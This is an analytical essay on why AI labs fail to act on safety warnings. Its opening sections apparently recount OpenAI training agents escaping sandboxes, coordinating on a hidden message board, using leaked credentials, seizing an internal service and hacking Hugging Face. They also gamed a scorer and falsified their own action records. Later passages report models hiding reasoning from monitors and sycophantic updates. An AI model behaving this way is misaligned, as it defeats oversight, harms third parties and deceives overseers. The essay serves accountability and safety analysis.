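OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. It said that agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in May, in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May some agents had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the board and that agents were getting online without permission.

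This was more than six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had also used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials in May, though it found no evidence linking this to the July attack. It seems nobody had all of these facts in early June, but someone who did could have seen that the models looked for a way out when a task was blocked, told each other what they found, and would use other people's accounts.

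The delay also mattered because these were training runs. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that models sometimes received positive rewards after getting round their restrictions. One of the models then in training went on to drive most of the attack, and OpenAI says the rewarded behaviour may have contributed. If so, the missed sighting in May left a risk in place and may also have allowed further training to make the model worse.

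On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The staff had some reason to discount the warnings. A hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, so most alarms during one are not signs of a real problem. An anonymous OpenAI employee also told TIME, as The Decoder reported, that models had "broken out of sandboxes before" and that the company always tried to patch the gaps. A responder who had seen several such gaps closed without harm could easily regard the next escape as routine.

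But the responders weren't judging a bare alarm. They had investigated it and found agents communicating and moving around in places where the test gave them no business to be. Stopping would have cost some delay to one evaluation. OpenAI later established that agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before and kept using it until 4 July, so the decision gave them another week. (The staff may not have known about the takeover when they made it.)

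The heavy traffic from the agents then crashed the service. After an alert on 5 July, a response team found the takeover, shut the service down, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

The team had treated the problem as a security flaw and fixed it reasonably well, but it did not address the models' tendency to look for flaws, so the fix lasted about a day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Yet one group of employees had seen the board in late May and another on 27 June. Of the cases OpenAI has disclosed, this is the clearest in which people at the company knew the relevant facts but no one person knew them all.

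### The attack and its discovery

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents had already gained administrator access to a research cluster. The investigation led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

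OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week, until the agents' activity against its own systems alerted it. Sabin reported that the agents could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left its systems alone after 13 July.

Some critics thought the attack also showed a failure to apply OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI said the model seemed to have met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the policy the same way. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. It later named Astra as its first model to reach that threshold, which implied that the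 July model had not reached it.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, but that model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A promise that depends on a capability threshold does little good if a model can pass the threshold during the test meant to measure it.

### OpenAI's verdict on itself

OpenAI published two documents on 26 August that differ slightly on the warnings. In the technical report, it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the shorter public summary it says they "should have". The summary also lists weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs of misalignment among the causes of the incident, an admission that explicitly covers the late-May sighting.

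OpenAI calculated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had studied this incident to improve the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. An alert also might not have prevented the break-in, since staff had received one on 27 June, two weeks beforehand, and let the test continue.

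OpenAI's new procedures address that problem by setting out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule would have required a pause by default, but only if the system had classed that alert as severe enough.

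In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. According to 凤凰网, a review afterwards found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day that OpenAI published its own findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because the company invited them back twice, the second time with a fuller set of records after they had pointed out gaps.

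They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the required answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers. They spent most of their effort on fooling that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

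Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, much as Claude Mythos 5 did that month in the UK AISI exercise. Some also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These agents were trying to deceive a scorer and not OpenAI's staff, but the falsifications are still a bad sign for any developer that hopes to catch the next incident by reading transcripts.

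Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and that a small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had hired, helped validate key findings. But the independent report does not check OpenAI's account of who saw what in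 late May or why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information other than the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, and I see no reason to doubt the main figures.

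A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations, if necessary by law. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants more access, including the ability to search training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. The criticism seems fair on the matter of warnings, because the terms allowed a detailed study of what the agents did but left it almost entirely to OpenAI to say what it had known.

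### Other developers, and the courts

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, Sabin reported. 凤凰网 also lists Google. These disclosures make it hard to blame the attack on one careless company, but OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behaviour, including about a dozen break-ins or attempted break-ins, according to the Times article. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, blamed poor security and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, but said the other companies weren't much better.

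Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, after the company had delayed the release of Astra. Attorneys general in other states asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of breaking its Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's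 complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages.

Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports and the strengthened safeguards, and said that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply is somewhat persuasive about fairness, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI had warnings and carried on.

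California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). This is much more plausible as a claim about the type of event than about the particular route. By early July, OpenAI's agents had already escaped their restrictions, reached the internet and taken over an internal service. But the agents attacked Hugging Face using flaws that nobody had known about, so calling the route foreseeable goes too far.

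The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company. A lawsuit can also force the release of internal records and require witnesses to testify under oath, which might establish when the two employees wrote to the executives and about which models.

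## Why do safety staff's warnings fail to change a lab's decision?

When two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring, the reply discussed the release schedule but not whether they were right. Most of the overridden warnings on record are similar. Often the warning came after somebody had already set the release date, or it was based on a hunch while the case for release had a number behind it. It's hard to find a case in which a leader agreed that a model was dangerous and released it anyway.

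### The Challenger launch decision

The best-studied case of an overridden safety warning is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas leak through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C), the coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers conferred in private, and the company withdrew its advice.

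Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, that the discussion the night before launch had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but that night they had to show that it wasn't, and they had too little data on how the seals behaved in the cold to do so.

Hot gas had also damaged the seals on earlier flights, though the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers came to accept a little more damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance. A group notices a departure from what it expected, finds a reason to accept it, and then judges the next departure against the new baseline. In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed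 the rules, which had gradually loosened to allow a dangerous fault. She rejected the popular story that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, more honest managers would not have helped much.

A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. NASA's space shuttles had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, there would have been about a 38% chance (0.96^24) of 24 safe flights in a row.

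The comparison between AI labs and NASA has limits. The O-rings had a written specification, and engineers could measure the damage to them. Nobody has a comparable specification for how often a model may mislead its users, so it is harder to say what counts as deviance. NASA also flew much the same booster repeatedly, while a lab's next model is a new and usually more capable system, so past luck is an even worse guide. NASA could not call back a shuttle after launch. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot call back what an AI agent has already done on the internet. Vaughan could use the commission's testimony and NASA's internal documents, whereas what is known about AI labs comes mostly from anonymous employees and the companies themselves.

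### Superalignment, 2023–2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote 20% of the computing capacity it had obtained so far to the problem over those four years. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved those who remained to other work.

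Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised share, according to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. The quarterly budget gave it much less. Researchers could request more between budgets, but these sources said leaders routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

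The promise was loose enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%, which might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The original announcement also pledged the capacity to the alignment problem, with the team as OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", so other teams' alignment work could arguably have counted. And the pledge covered only the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI would have kept its promise by giving the team 5% of that amount each year, but if the company's total capacity doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

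Denying a safety team resources also weakens its later warnings. Researchers have to train models and run experiments on them to show that a future model could deceive its supervisors. Without the computing power to do this, their concern remains speculative, and executives can reasonably ask why it should get scarce chips. Superalignment published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

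The team's influence inside the company depended heavily on Ilya Sutskever, its co-leader and OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he never came back to work after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its computing budget. Five of them said the shortage of computing power got worse after the boardroom fight, though another said it had existed from the start.

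Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company.

Resigning in public is probably the strongest warning an employee can give, but they can give it only once, and it leaves fewer people to give the next one. Suppose four people on a team of ten think a launch is unsafe. If three of them resign, the share of doubters falls from 40% to about 14%, although nobody has changed their mind. A manager who asks the team about the next launch will find them much more comfortable. Leike seems to have seen this problem. Goldman (2024) reported that in his parting posts he told the remaining staff that he believed they could change the company's culture and that he was counting on them.

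Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving. But they wanted more emphasis on rigorous testing of the models then in development and less on theories about controlling future ones. This is a real disagreement about research strategy. A leader could hold their view without being indifferent to safety, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the 20%.

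### A launch date set before the tests

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new process for assessing catastrophic risks. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party celebrating the launch. In a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, three people said that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. The testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

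A fixed release date can make a warning fail even if nobody overrules it. Testers have less time to find a problem, and if they find one on the sixth day of seven, they have one day left to show that it is serious. Reviewers also have less time. OpenAI told its Safety Advisory Group in advance that the group would have only a limited period to study the GPT-4o results.

A member of the testing team gave the Post a more favourable account. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, and that the team had rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. Company leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan was sensible because a bad result wouldn't require cancelling the launch, but it could help only with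 problems that appeared within the week.

OpenAI's critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, so this is better evidence of a poor process than of a dangerous release. The testing team's representative recalled saying, "Let's not do it again". OpenAI's spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged the stress on staff and promised more time in future.

Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers even less time. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, and that testing had become less thorough. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) noted that the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety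 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that GPT-4 had received six months of testing in 2023 and that a current tester called the new pace "reckless".

Fewer days of testing doesn't necessarily mean worse testing, because automated tests run faster than human ones and a modest update to a familiar model shouldn't need six months. The complaint about thoroughness is therefore more damaging than the number of days, but harder for an outsider to check.

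### Numbers against a feeling

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains with unusual frankness how the company came to release it.

The standard evaluations had looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The small group seemed to like it. But some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk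 for a while. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The word "only" in that description suggests where the burden of proof lay. Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose one update in five has a serious fault, and experts feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault rises from 20% to 43% (0.12 divided by 0.28). A company that launches only when it is 95% confident that an update is sound would hold this one back, while a company that holds back only updates it is 95% confident are faulty would launch it. Given the same evidence and experts, the decision depends entirely on the burden of proof whenever the chance of a serious fault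 is between 5% and 95%.

The numbers favoring the update were also less independent of its training than they looked. That training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then included the same kind of ratings among its measures, so the model scored well by pleasing users, as it had learned to do. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague discomfort, which was the only evidence in the process that came from another source.

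OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. The original mistake did fairly little harm because OpenAI could withdraw the chatbot update in about 24 hours. The same reasoning would do more harm with an agent that can act on other people's systems before anyone notices.

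### When nothing happened last time

The 2026 incidents are the closest parallel to the O-rings. According to one employee, OpenAI's models had escaped from sandboxes before, and a run of harmless escapes may have made the next one look routine.

Something similar may have happened with safeguards inside the labs. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that developers often ran models internally without the safeguards used on the public versions. He said this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one. OpenAI has said that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's Claude models were running without their usual safety monitoring when they broke into three companies' systems.

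Testers have a decent reason to switch off some safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent them from finding out how well a model can hack. That reason doesn't justify switching off the monitoring, which would only have recorded what the model did. Normalisation of deviance would explain how an exception for one purpose turned into a general habit, but neither company has published the decisions that would confirm it. Leaving the monitoring off may also have been a simple mistake.

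Labs sometimes treat a near-miss as a warning. Gioino noted that OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after the escape it disclosed in September 2026. By then, the Hugging Face attack had made it much harder to argue that escapes were harmless.

### The staff warnings of November 2026

In late November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a broader set of warnings, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to mislead the people monitoring them.

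Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would put profit first, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to do more security work.

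The warnings Mills described had not yet failed. The models were still unreleased, as most of the worried employees wanted, and the fear about profits concerned decisions that executives had not yet made. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but they are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree.

Keeping a model inside the company may not remove the risk either. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this. Internal use is also harder for staff to oppose. A public launch has a date and a formal decision, so staff know when to object and to whom. There is no such moment for a model that colleagues already use every day, and stopping its use means taking away a tool they rely on.

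### Pressure from the government

In all these cases, the pressure to proceed came from inside the company or from its market. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a lab's leaders hold to a limit that a government wants removed.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without human control). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

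On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier as a threat to national security. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

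Meanwhile, rivals were reportedly negotiating for the work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand staff at the two companies asked their employers to resist the same demands. The staff accused the government of dividing the companies through "fear that the other will give in". Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows how this works on a single objector, whose complaint looks like one company's quirk if no competitor has complained.

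Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and that it had since abandoned most of the memorandum's argument. Immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still seeking a contract with Anthropic.

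On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. It also accepted that the Pentagon could fear Anthropic would "manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Lin had found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military was running it. The two findings are compatible, because a company could in principle build a refusal into a model before delivering it.

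Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work.

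Anthropic's two limits restricted how a customer could use Claude, and Anthropic was willing to go on supplying it for everything else. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how the government would treat a company that withheld a model because its safety staff thought it was misaligned. The two cases overlap somewhat, because one of Anthropic's reasons was that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

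It does suggest what a refusal can cost. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. Executives at other labs will have noticed, and if a safety team asks for a delay that would upset a military customer, they now have one more reason to hope the team is wrong.

### Why leaders sometimes have a point

An executive at a frontier lab hears many warnings, and some of them are wrong. Safety researchers' job is to look for danger, and their teams' budgets and standing depend partly on finding it. Delay harms users as well as shareholders, and an executive who stopped work at every objection would never release anything.

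How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose leaders receive 100 warnings in a year, five of them correct, and acting on any warning does one unit of harm through delay. If ignoring a correct warning does 10 units of harm, ignoring them all does 50 and heeding them all does 100, so a company that had to choose one policy would do better to ignore them. If ignoring a correct warning does 50 units of harm, ignoring them all does 250, and the company would do better to heed them. In both cases, a leader who ignores every warning will be right 95 times out of 100, and may conclude that their judgement is excellent.

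An executive and a safety researcher could agree on how often warnings are correct and still disagree about a launch, partly because they may be weighing different losses. The company bears most of the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

The public evidence is also a skewed sample. Employees rarely contact reporters when a manager listens to them and postpones a launch, so leaks select for conflict. But conflicts can also go unreported. Kahn reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company, or even if they acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Such a clause could keep people quiet even if it was never enforced.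 Nobody knows whether the unreported cases are mostly warnings that leaders heeded or warnings that employees kept to themselves.

### A record that could settle it

A lab could answer much of this question by having staff log each concern as it arose. Each entry would need the date, the model, what the person feared would happen, how likely they thought it was, what they wanted done, who decided, and why. Somebody would have to revisit every entry after a fixed period, perhaps a year, and record what happened. The log would also have to include unremarkable cases, such as withdrawn concerns and week-long launch delays that nobody outside the lab noticed.

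The share of warnings that leaders acted on would not by itself show whether they could tell correct warnings from mistaken ones. Suppose the log held 100 warnings, of which 20 proved correct, and leaders had acted on 8 of those 20 and on 32 of the other 80. They would have acted on 40% of each group, which is no better than choosing warnings at random, even though acting on 40% of all warnings might sound like taking safety seriously.

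Warnings that people acted on are hard to score, because the delay may have prevented the predicted harm. A company could sometimes find out whether a warning was right by testing the held-back version in isolation. Otherwise, people who don't know what the leaders decided could judge each warning on the evidence available at the time, which would also guard against hindsight bias.

Even without such a log, a developer could publish the launch date it first planned for each model, the actual date, and the number of days testers had with the final version. With those figures, outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI gave its testers more time after GPT-4o, as it said it would.

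## What makes a lab more likely to act on a warning?

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had reached the right people, but by their account nothing changed. Before a lab acts on a warning, someone has to report it without losing their job, it has to reach a person who can stop a training run or a launch, and a board may have to overrule a chief executive who disagrees. It also helps if everyone involved expects outsiders to hear about the warning eventually.

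### Reporting a concern

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed rules for the first stage. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously or by name. The possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate every report, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board each quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate.

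Warnings are more likely to get through if staff send them to a second person as well as their manager. Suppose the manager passes on half the warnings they receive. If the second person also passes on half, and decides independently, three quarters of the warnings get through. The benefit is smaller if both answer to the same impatient boss, because they will tend to hold back the same warnings.

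The main weakness is that the process covers only "potential noncompliance with this policy". Much of what Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk low is now in the policy as a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. If Anthropic follows every step and an employee still thinks a model is dangerous, the employee has no breach to report. In early 2026, Anthropic added a way to ask informal questions about possible violations, which should help when it's unclear whether the policy was broken.

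Anthropic also promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. With that many readers, a problem is harder to hide, because someone may connect what separate teams have seen. At OpenAI, nobody made that connection about the agents' message board.

### What whistleblower law covers

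California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's requirements. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, and can take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and report to their directors every quarter.

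The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices a problem, may not be protected. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not list journalists among the people an employee may tell.

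SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered the OpenAI emails. The people who wrote them may not have worked in risk assessment, and a gap in monitoring is not obviously a specific danger of mass casualties. No one has reported that OpenAI punished them, either. Their problem was that executives didn't act, which protection from retaliation doesn't fix.

Elsewhere in the United States, whistleblower protection depends mostly on whether somebody has broken a law. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained about this in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, because no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the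 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), so its staff should now have that protection if they report that the company misled investors about a model's safety. But taking a terrible risk openly isn't fraud, so the Act may not protect employees who warn about one.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, whether or not anyone broke a law. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

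European protection also depends on a breach of law, but it covers more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect people who go public, for instance when the danger is imminent. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. It is unclear how much this helps a researcher employed in San Francisco.

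### Someone who can stop the work

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, and makes the final judgement on a risk report together with the chief executive. This appears to give the officer a veto, but the chief executive can presumably replace the officer. Until October 2026, Anthropic had a published goal of auditing the alignment of its models, including some that it used only internally, but according to its *Previous goals* (2026), the officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit is complete.

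Other developers assign the authority differently. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sent plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to internal councils, and Meta's 2025 framework relied on senior decision-makers. None of these arrangements gives the final decision to someone whose only job is safety.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how common such safeguards are. Working at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, they scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice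 among the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks afterwards. It had the highest combined score, which reflects what the companies had together shown to be possible, but also the largest gap. The median company reached about 27% of the combined score, compared with 34% to 44% in the other areas. This is rather damning, because companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

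Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They also scored the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. A company may score low because it writes little down. A high score doesn't guarantee much either, since Anthropic scored highest and its models still broke into outside systems during tests. SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal weight, because a large developer that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But according to the study, it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public.

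In an emergency, giving authority to people further down the company may matter more. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams decide whether to pause, so nobody has to persuade an executive first. The main expense is computing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

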